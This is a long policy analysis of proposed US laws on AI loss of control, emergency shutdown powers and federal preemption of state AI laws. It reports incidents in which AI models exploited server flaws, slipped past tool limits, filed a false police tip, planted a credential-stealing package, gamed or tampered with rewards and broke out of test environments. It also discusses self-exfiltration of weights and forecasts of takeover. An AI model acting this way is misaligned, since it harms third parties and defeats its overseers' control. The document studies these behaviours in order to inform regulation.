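Suddenly shutting down a model can be dangerous if hospitals or utilities depend on it. The Kill Switch Act directs CISA to consider this danger when it writes its general rules, but the clause on emergency orders refers only to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The sponsors could require the Secretary to weigh the harm from the shutdown as well, and to allow time to switch to backups where lives depend on the service.

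### Copies beyond the developer's reach

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and no order to the developer can recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act's orders would apply to modified versions of a banned model, but they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, which may not include a company that only publishes weights. CISA would have to consider how companies make weights available when it revised the definitions, so it could try to close that gap.

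For open models, the power to stop a release matters far more than the power to stop a model afterward. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary block publication if evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk emerged beforehand. The Kill Switch Act would allow this only if the model had already caused an incident outside testing.

A similar problem would arise if the coding agent had copied its own weights to a rented server, because the developer's switch would turn off every copy except that one. Neither House bill expressly lets the government order a cloud company to shut off a server because a model is running on it. The company hosting the copy might not know it was there and would not be acting in concert with the developer.

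The FBI could also use other laws. In 2021 it got a court's permission to remove hackers' backdoors from hundreds of private email servers in the United States, and it could seek similar permission here. Most cloud companies would also cooperate if they knew what to look for. A frontier model needs a lot of expensive hardware, which narrows the search. None of this would work quickly if the copy had spread to several countries, some of them unfriendly to the United States.

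Limits on outgoing data would make escape less likely, and detailed network logs would make a copy easier to find, but neither bill's shutdown provisions require these precautions. A company cannot shut down a copy of its model that it cannot find, so Lieu and Moran could add both precautions to the list of abilities companies must maintain.

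## The argument over whether loss of control needs a federal law

The case for a federal law on loss of control rests on four premises:

1. AI models can act against their developers' intentions in ways that matter.
2. Developers will not deal with this well enough on their own.
3. The federal government can improve on what developers do.
4. The improvement is worth its cost, including any cost to innovation and to competition with China.

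A lawmaker who doubts any one of these has a reason to vote no.

### Do models act against their developers' intentions?

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

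While making up and performing example tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police tip form. It wrote that it recalled "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the site gave no description. Police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The incident looks more like a badly specified task than a model defying its developer.

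In another case, which is harder to excuse, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran its own commands on the server. A person who did this could face prosecution. Anthropic classed most of the October cases as "persistence," meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, and said they had "minimal real-world impact."

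The incidents Anthropic had disclosed in July did more damage. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, IT Brief New Zealand reported. One belonged to a security company, and the model's code stole the company's credentials and used them to get into more of its infrastructure.

Skeptics answer that these models were following instructions. Anthropic's testers had asked them to hack, told them they were in a simulation, and run them in an environment that an outside partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the cause as "not a model deciding to break out." Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected to the phrase "going rogue" because the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told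 them to do," Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic did not accept that defense of its own models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security but also two faults in the models. They may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm there to solve a test. To try to reproduce the problem, the company trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a reward, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations. So a developer can accidentally produce a much more dangerous model through training flaws it may not notice. Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of its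 training exercises that spring.

How often models behave this way depends on what they can access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access to be examined more closely. The search found four incidents of unauthorized access to outside systems, all of which the company already knew about. That is reassuring about ordinary training and testing. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs of the British AI Security Institute's hacking test, which gave models live internet access. Because companies are giving agents more access every year, the British test's result may be the better indicator of future risk, though neither result describes how models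 behave in customer use.

The evidence that models act against their developers' intentions is strong. The harm so far has consisted of stolen credentials, false information and the cost of investigating and repairing other people's systems, and nobody has reported a death.

### Forecasts of an AI takeover

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover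 risk next year at about 10%*).

In an interview the same month, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen. If both estimates cover the same period, and a takeover would require AI that powerful, they imply that such a system would take over about 30% of the time:

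0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.3

Someone could therefore disagree with Christiano either about how fast AI is improving or about how hard it would be to control a very capable system.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with Christiano mostly about control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that organizations adopt new technology slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and that people can limit what an AI system can do through restricted permissions, monitoring and audits, whether or not its goals are sound. In a 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. That criticism also applies to Christiano's 10% estimate. The incidents of 2026 weaken their argument about adoption, because the worst ones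 occurred in training and testing, before customers could decide whether to use the systems.

Other skeptics doubt the reasoning behind fears of losing control of AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for computing with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has for years called fears of a takeover overblown and argued that language models lack basic abilities such as planning. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee what a technology this important will do, and that any detailed story about the future, including one that ends in extinction, is improbable. But that uncertainty gives no reason to expect a safe outcome either.

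President Trump rejects the forecasts completely. On September 14 he wrote that he was breaking the "Hoax" that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World," and called it wilder than the Russia investigation of his first term (RTL Today, *I am the hoax buster*, 2026). He asked why company leaders would want regulation that would bankrupt them. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex," and that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September warnings were a coordinated campaign tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

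Trump's question about motives is fair, because large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. That is a good reason to read each bill's thresholds carefully. But some of the evidence came from organizations without that motive. Hugging Face reported its break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, and a British government body reported its own testing accident.

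### Can the companies police themselves?

House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks that fears of extinction are overstated and that the companies can handle the rest. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on September 15, adding that if they wanted to slow down, they should. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, disagreed with Trump's use of the word "hoax" but also wanted the industry to go first. Roll Call reported that he proposed "a kind of Manhattan Project" in which companies would work out their own rules and the penalties for breaking them. Congress could then turn some of those rules into law.

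A good deal supports this view. Developers know their models better than any official does, and they have a commercial reason to keep them under control, because few businesses will buy an agent that attacks third parties. Anthropic has taken several steps that no law required. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training after it saw Mythos Preview gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month, and that spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. After the July incidents it built software to block escape attempts as they happen. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, the company also reported substantial progress on models resorting to blackmail, a problem its earlier tests had exposed.

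Self-policing also failed in places at Anthropic. The company admitted that its tests had relied mostly on one layer of defense, that staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training exercises, and that by spring it was producing those exercises faster than it could check them. One of its four incidents happened in January, and the company found it in August. Claude submitted the Philadelphia tip on July 18, but Anthropic did not discover it until September 28 and told the police more than a week later. The police called the delay "unacceptable." Google said nothing publicly about a May test in which its Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites until The Wall Street Journal asked, according to a Verge report that Bot Mutiny summarizes. Google said the model had stopped each time.

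Part of the problem is that developers do not bear all the costs of their mistakes. Suppose better containment would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $30 million in expected damage, of which $25 million would fall on other companies. The developer would be spending $10 million to save itself $5 million, so it has a financial reason not to, even though the net saving to everyone together would be $20 million. Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back to the developer, but only if victims find out whose model attacked them.

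Competition makes this worse, since a company that stops to fix its training loses time to one that does not. In its August post, Anthropic distinguishes the pace a company sets for itself from the pace of the whole field, and says that the second requires "coordination between government and industry." Following Johnson's advice to slow down voluntarily could also break antitrust law if rivals agree to limit their own development, so even a self-regulating industry might need Congress's help. Senators have already tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the defense bill.

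Tillis is closer to the sponsors than Johnson is, because he accepts that rules need consequences. If companies wrote their standards first, Congress would have something practical to enforce. But the companies might write standards they already meet.

### What could the government add?

Trump wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies." He is partly right. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models with export controls in June, prosecutors can charge people who use AI to commit crimes, and victims can sue for negligence. But the main federal anti-hacking law punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. If a model breaks into a company's computers from a faulty test environment, its developer probably did not intend the break-in, and prosecutors cannot charge the model.

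These powers also do not give officials a routine way to learn about an escape. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports of some incidents, but no general federal rule does. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) argues for a federal law mainly on these grounds. Knapp, who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for such laws, says developers lack clear legal obligations and agencies lack formal direction.

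A better objection is that the government would do the job badly. Agencies struggle to match what companies pay AI researchers, existing tests cannot measure how likely an escape is, and even the experienced British institute had an accident. Christiano said in Toronto that a capable system could also frustrate a government's attempt to shut it down by recruiting human allies and confusing the public about who was to blame (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A statutory power to order a shutdown would not solve that problem, although clear authority might reduce the confusion.

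Hawley and Blumenthal reply that companies should not grade their own work. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote to congressional leaders in September, in a letter obtained by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the government's AI testing center who now works at the AI oversight lab Transluce, said Anthropic's October report showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification." His statement supports outside checking, though not necessarily by federal employees.

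The best evidence that government could help concerns incident reports, which require much less expertise than testing. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its July incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have gone on using the same faulty test environments, and nobody would have warned the companies its models had attacked. A reporting law would make such warnings routine, even when companies preferred to keep quiet, as long as officials passed on what they learned. Opponents point out that OpenAI made its disclosure voluntarily, but it did so after the victim had already gone public.

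### Innovation and competition with China

Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation," and at his September press conference he warned that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development. Trump makes the same argument more forcefully in posts that Solender and RTL Today quote. He calls AI and data centers the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History," says that China will do nothing to hinder AI, and insists that the United States must not lose the race.

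The argument is strongest against rules that delay a model. A three-month review matters a great deal if a Chinese rival is three months behind, and the SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of development would be even closer to the moratorium Johnson fears. The argument is much weaker against a duty to report an escape within 72 hours, which would take a few employees some time. The FRONTIER Act's audits and verifiers fall in between, because they would require money and staff but would not normally delay a release.

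Some safety rules would help the United States compete. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal the most powerful system during its development. The risk of theft is a reason to support the bills' rules on securing model weights, even for those who reject the pause.

Opponents are right that sponsors have published no careful estimate of what their bills would cost. One reason the two sides talk past each other is that the value of any safety rule depends on the chance of disaster without it. Suppose that a takeover would kill a tenth of the US population, about 34 million people, whom federal agencies would value at roughly $440 trillion, and that a law would remove one percent of the risk:

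benefit = p × 0.01 × $440 trillion

The law is worth about $440 billion in a year if p is Christiano's 10%, but only about $4.4 million if p is one in a million, less than a large company might spend on lawyers to comply with it. The calculation treats uncertain inputs as known, but it shows how reasonable people can disagree about whether the same bill is worth its cost.

The case for reporting and containment rules does not depend on that dispute, because they can be worthwhile just for preventing ordinary break-ins like those of 2026, even if nobody ever comes close to a takeover. A power to block a model's release is harder to justify without believing that something much worse is possible.

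### Could extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Some critics want more AI regulation but think Congress is worrying about the wrong dangers. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, more than 100 unions and campaign groups, including the AFL-CIO and Amnesty International, signed an open letter complaining that governments were preoccupied with remote risks while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. The same year, the consumer group Public Citizen published *Sorry in Advance!*, a catalog of the harms it expected from the rush to release AI products, such as consumer manipulation and the loss of workers' rights.

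These groups have a reasonable concern about how Congress spends its time. Committees can hold only so many hearings, and the companies may prefer a debate about future catastrophes to one about their current products. The FRONTIER Act's list of catastrophic risks also does not cover a hiring program that rejects 100,000 qualified applicants because of their race, since nobody has died and no property has been damaged. A law that dealt only with catastrophe but overrode state laws on related subjects could leave such applicants worse off, depending on which laws it overrode.

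The evidence that concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about the other is weak, however. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public opinion, not lawmakers' attention, but Congress's record also suggests that concern about loss of control had not prevented action on present harms. Congress had enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with a present harm, and nothing on loss of control.

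The Risk Evaluation Act is also meant to cover both present harms and loss of control, since it counts serious damage to civil liberties and labor markets as adverse incidents. Loss of control can also be a present harm. Philadelphia police responded to a false tip from Claude by pointing out that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators." A duty to report and correct such incidents would help people who have no interest in superintelligence.

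### Where the two sides differ

Few opponents deny that the incidents of 2026 happened, but they disagree with supporters about how much worse such incidents could get, who is likely to catch them, and how serious the drawbacks of involving the government would be. New evidence could change minds on all three questions.

| Question | Evidence that would favor a law | Evidence that would count against one |
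|---|---|---|
| How severe could loss of control become? | A model outside any test hides from its developer's staff or resists their attempts to stop it | Incidents become rarer and milder as companies give more capable agents more access |
| Will developers deal with it themselves? | Outside auditors find serious incidents that companies missed or kept quiet | Auditors with full access find that companies had already caught and fixed the serious ones |
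| Can government do better? | Reports filed under state laws lead other developers to find and fix the same flaw | Officials collect reports and do nothing with them, or government testers cause more accidents |
| Is the cost acceptable? | Developers under state reporting and audit rules release models as fast as before | Reviews delay releases by months while Chinese developers catch up |
| Do extreme risks displace present harms? | Congress passes rules on both, or uses the same reports and audits for both | Congress passes a law on catastrophe alone and drops pending bills on jobs, privacy or discrimination |

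## How loss-of-control rules became tied to overriding state law

By the summer of 2026, a member of Congress who wanted a federal rule on loss of control usually had to accept limits on state AI laws as well. A year earlier, Republican leaders had tried to stop states from regulating AI but had offered no federal safety rules in return, and the Senate had rejected the idea almost unanimously.

### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

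On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium applied to state laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but allowed laws that made AI easier to adopt. It did not replace the state laws with federal rules. If a model had escaped from a laboratory in California, the state could not have enforced a law requiring a report, and no federal law would have required one.

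The sponsors used budget reconciliation to avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement, and senators tied the moratorium to the budget by rewriting it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Senator Blackburn, who wanted to protect a Tennessee law against copying musicians' voices, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Cruz but abandoned it a day later. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Tillis cast the only vote to keep it.

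The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz had championed the moratorium and voted to remove it only after the compromise collapsed. Still, 40 state attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to drop it, and its sponsors evidently could not count on even a simple majority for a ban that offered states nothing in return.

No state had a law on frontier-model incidents in force that July. California's governor signed one, SB 53, on September 29, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. AI companies now had specific duties under state law that they might want Congress to remove, and congressional staff had legislative text to copy.

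### The defense bill and the December order

By November 19, 2025, Republicans were again seeking support for language to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana considered adding it to the annual defense authorization act, and President Trump publicly backed the idea. But the defense act needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and some Republicans objected too. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense act was the wrong place for the language, and the final text left it out.

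Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to fight state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money a federal broadband program had left after paying for new networks. The Senate's version of the moratorium had also relied on broadband money.

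Four days later, Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Butler is right that the order did not override any state law by itself, because telling federal lawyers to sue does not change the law. The task force must persuade a court that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or regulation, or violates the Constitution, for example by overburdening interstate commerce.

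The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put forward one such theory on July 1, 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the theory worked against Colorado's law, which mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems, it would be much harder to use against a duty to report escapes. Congress has not passed a law on that subject, so a developer can obey California's reporting rule without breaking a federal one.

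A lawsuit can still pressure a state before any court rules. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's law, and on May 14 the governor signed a milder replacement that relies mainly on notices. But Colorado's legislators were trying to revise the law before Trump's order, so the suits may not have been decisive. Other states kept legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them not to.

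### From a ban to a bargain

The December order had also asked White House advisers to recommend legislation. Their framework, released on March 20, 2026, called for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Broadband Breakfast reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, praised the framework's urgency, while EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach that "imposes strict requirements on companies."

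Senator Marsha Blackburn had helped defeat the moratorium, but she was willing to override state laws if Congress replaced them. Biometric Update reported in March that she had called for "one federal rulebook for AI." According to a summary from her office, her proposal would require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also bar states from regulating how those developers manage catastrophic risk.

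Obernolte came to a similar position from the other direction, having supported the 2025 moratorium. Bullock writes that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before he persuaded Trahan. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support the bill.

Outside the budget process, a preemption bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats had no reason to give up state laws without getting something in return. Supporters of safety rules needed Republican votes and the president's signature, and many Republicans and technology companies wanted preemption above all. The new state laws made a trade easier to draft, because Congress could adopt their main duties nationally and bar states from enforcing their own versions.

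The June 4 draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, it would have required safety frameworks, incident reports and outside verification. The section on state law in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the text from Jay Obernolte's office, was titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development."

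*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, uses "federalize" and "preempt" for different groups of state laws. The federalized laws are SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, whose main duties would become national. The preempted laws are a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another California law requiring watermarks on AI-generated content. The draft offered no equivalent federal mandate for every developer in place of these. The bill itself did not distinguish between the two terms, as Roll Call noted, so states would have lost the power to enforce both groups.

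Trahan's office said the three-year limit would force Congress to stay engaged. It would also have given supporters of stronger rules some leverage in 2029, when companies that wanted to keep preemption would have had to ask Congress to renew it. But Roll Call reported that the authority of CAISI, the main federal overseer, would also have expired after three years. If Congress had done nothing, states would have regained their powers, but CAISI could no longer have run the federal system.

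### Bullock's case against the June trade

Bullock admired the draft's federal safety rules but thought its preemption of state law would make the draft do more harm than good overall. Much of his argument concerns the word "specifically" in the preemption clause. Some commentators thought the clause would override only the three state frontier-safety laws and others like them, but Bullock expected courts to consider what a state law does as well as the subject it names.

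He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Only the federal government could regulate how slaughterhouses operated, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated their operations. Similarly, a state might ban the sale of any AI model whose developer had not trained it to accept shutdown commands. A developer could comply only by changing how it trained the model, so a court would probably treat the law as regulating development, not just sales.

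On that reading, the draft would have affected state laws well beyond those on catastrophic risk. Bullock expected it to override a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state laws on child safety in chatbots as well. He was more concerned about laws that states had not yet written. He thought states would build on the existing frontier laws as models became more dangerous, passing measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026.

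Bullock favored "one-to-one preemption," in which Congress would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports only where it created strong federal rules on the same subjects. The July bill came much closer to this. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, he called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," though he still saw flaws. Trahan's office said the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the preemption proposed in June, also came to support the bill after the sponsors narrowed it.

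### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 9 of the bill that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer manages and tests for catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification of that work;
- reports to government of safety or security incidents.

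The third area includes "loss of control over a deployed model," but the bill gives this only as one example of a safety or security incident. It also covers other events during development, training or evaluation that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm. So even though the example is limited to deployed models, a state that required developers to report escapes during testing would probably lose in court, unless it could show that the escapes had no bearing on that potential.

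It is less clear what "new" means. If it means passed after the federal act, section 9 would affect only those later laws, and California could keep enforcing SB 53. If it means additional to the federal duties, a state could keep a rule that required nothing more than the federal act did. The sponsors evidently intended neither result for the existing frontier laws, since the summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But judges start with the text Congress enacts, and a state attorney general would have a respectable argument for the first reading. The sponsors could settle the question by naming the laws they want to override.

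The preemption would also cover more developers than the federal duties do. Those duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size. Suppose a company trains a model with half that much computing and the model escapes. The company would have no federal duty to report the escape, and section 9 would probably stop a state from enforcing its own law requiring small developers to report escapes. If federal officials used their power to raise the compute threshold, more developers would be in this position. Limiting section 9 to developers that have federal duties would fix the mismatch.

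States would keep several powers that matter for loss of control. They could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, such as negligence law. They could also regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because section 9 does not mention retaliation against employees. This is important because the July bill has no such protections of its own.

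A state could perhaps also require developers to be able to shut a model down, since the rule would require no disclosure, audit or report and so falls outside the three areas. But the state would have trouble enforcing it. Section 9 would bar the state from requiring outside checks of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, even by the state's own officials, and from requiring the developer to report that a shutdown mechanism had failed. A company might also argue that the rule conflicts with the federal system as a whole.

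Preemption could also begin before the federal duties do. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would take effect when the president signed the bill. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for developers' federal incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. For up to six months, states might be unable to enforce their reporting laws while the federal government had no working system to receive reports. The sponsors could avoid this by delaying preemption on each subject until the matching federal duty began.

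The July bill as introduced does not include the June draft's three-year limit on preemption, although some press reports said it did. The sponsors' summary does not include the limit either. Preemption under the July bill would be narrower than under the June draft, but it would last until Congress repealed it. Companies would therefore not need to return to Congress in 2029, and supporters of stronger rules would have less to bargain with.

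In return, the bill would give state attorneys general a part in federal enforcement. Those who signed up would receive incident reports and could sue developers for the federal penalties. But a suit by the US attorney general would bar states from later suing the same company for the same violations, and would pause any such state case already under way. A federal administration that wanted to go easy on a company could therefore delay a state's case by filing its own and pursuing it slowly.

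### Two incidents under three sets of rules

SB 53 requires a developer to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws, like the FRONTIER Act, require a faster warning if someone is in imminent danger.

The definitions of an incident matter more than the deadlines. SB 53 counts loss of control as an incident only when it causes "death or bodily injury." The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June federal draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm. The July bill does not require it for loss of control either.

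Suppose a large developer with customers in both states learns on a Monday that its model copied itself to a rented server and ran there all weekend. In the first version, nobody was hurt. In the second, the copy interfered with a hospital's computers and a patient was injured, but the danger has passed. The table is based on the assumptions that courts accept the sponsors' reading of section 9, that both state laws are in effect, and that Trahan's revised bill keeps the 72-hour deadline.

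| | No federal law | Section 9 as introduced | Trahan's November floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape with no injury | Neither state's loss-of-control clause requires a report | Federal report within 72 hours | Federal report within 72 hours |
| Escape with an injured patient, under California's rule | State report within 15 days | State rule overridden; federal report within 72 hours | State rule probably gives way as the weaker one |
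| The same escape, under New York's rule | State report within 72 hours | State rule overridden; federal report within 72 hours | Unclear, because the deadline is the same |
| Attempted escape that a firewall blocks | No report | Probably no report | Federal report |
| A later state law requiring reports of harmless escapes within 24 hours | Allowed | Overridden | Survives |

Both state laws also cover models that deceive their developers in ways that show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The harmless escape might qualify if, for example, the model had falsified its logs. Otherwise, a company could comply with both laws without reporting the escape to either state government.

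California's loss-of-control clause also would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, because neither company reported any injuries. Judged only on current reporting rules for loss of control, the FRONTIER Act is better than the state laws it would override.

The main drawback of section 9 is that it would limit what states could do later. California could make harmless escapes reportable by deleting a few words from SB 53, and its legislature has had good reason to consider this since July. Under section 9, only Congress could make such changes, and Congress has yet to match the frontier-safety law that California passed in one legislative session.

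### Trahan's floor

Trahan's November 19 summary replaced the July clause with "floor preemption," under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text by November 29.

It can be hard to say which of two laws is more protective. New York's law sets the same deadline as the FRONTIER Act and defines loss of control more narrowly, but it allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The federal maximum is $1 million, though it applies for each day a violation continues. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might decide New York's was weaker and override all of it. If it compared them clause by clause, New York might keep its higher fines but lose its definition.

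Trahan could avoid much of this litigation by letting a state rule stand whenever a company can obey both it and the federal rule. A company can easily report to both the federal government and New York. California's 15-day deadline would also stand, but it would do little harm because the company would already have reported to the federal government. SB 53 also lets California officials accept a federal report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least equivalent, so some duplicate reporting could end without action by Congress.

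A floor gives companies much less of what they wanted from the bargain, because they would take on the federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state law. If several states set different rules for reporting escapes, a developer would in practice have to meet the strictest deadline and the broadest definition. This appeals to supporters of state authority because one state could raise the standard for the whole country.

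### The Senate plan and Anthropic's draft

Stan reported that the plan Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September would also override state AI laws. No text had been published, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the plan would affect a few laws on frontier models or many on other subjects. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

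The scope matters especially for loss of control because Cruz's description of the talks mentioned only biological and nuclear threats. If the senators required developers to guard only against weapons but overrode every state law on frontier models, they would remove California's loss-of-control rule without replacing it. Limiting preemption to the risks that the federal duties cover, as Bullock recommended, would prevent this.

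Anthropic's confidential draft would also have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc reported that when safety advocates objected, the company said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Because Anthropic had supported SB 53 in 2025, a draft that might have weakened state law was bound to attract attention. Until the company publishes its revision, it is hard to judge which state duties it wants Congress to remove.

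### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that AI is a national market and needs one set of rules. Jay Obernolte's office presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations." The CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimated that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

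Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If preemption produced only half the extra tax revenue Wagener expects, the total would fall to about $320 billion. More importantly, the estimate covers state AI laws in general, most of which do not concern loss of control. Only three states had frontier-safety laws by the summer of 2026, and those laws are very similar. The cost of sending incident reports to three state agencies can be only a tiny part of $600 billion.

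A better argument for national rules is that the federal government can do things that states cannot. Bullock doubts that Illinois could run a complicated auditing program for technology companies in other states, however well its legislators wrote the law. The Commerce Department can write detailed technical rules, and other federal agencies can share classified intelligence with it. A model that escapes in California can attack computers in Ohio within seconds, so one national office that receives every report is more likely to notice a pattern than state offices that each receive only a few.

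These are strong reasons to have a federal law but weaker reasons to forbid state ones. A federal office can collect reports from every developer whether or not California also receives them. Preemption is easier to justify where state rules would conflict, for example if one state required a developer to delete an escaped model's weights and another required it to preserve them as evidence.

### The case for leaving states free to act

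Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake." He told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a "federal ceiling," and argued that state lawmakers had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. His group considered the July bill an improvement but still described its preemption language as controversial.

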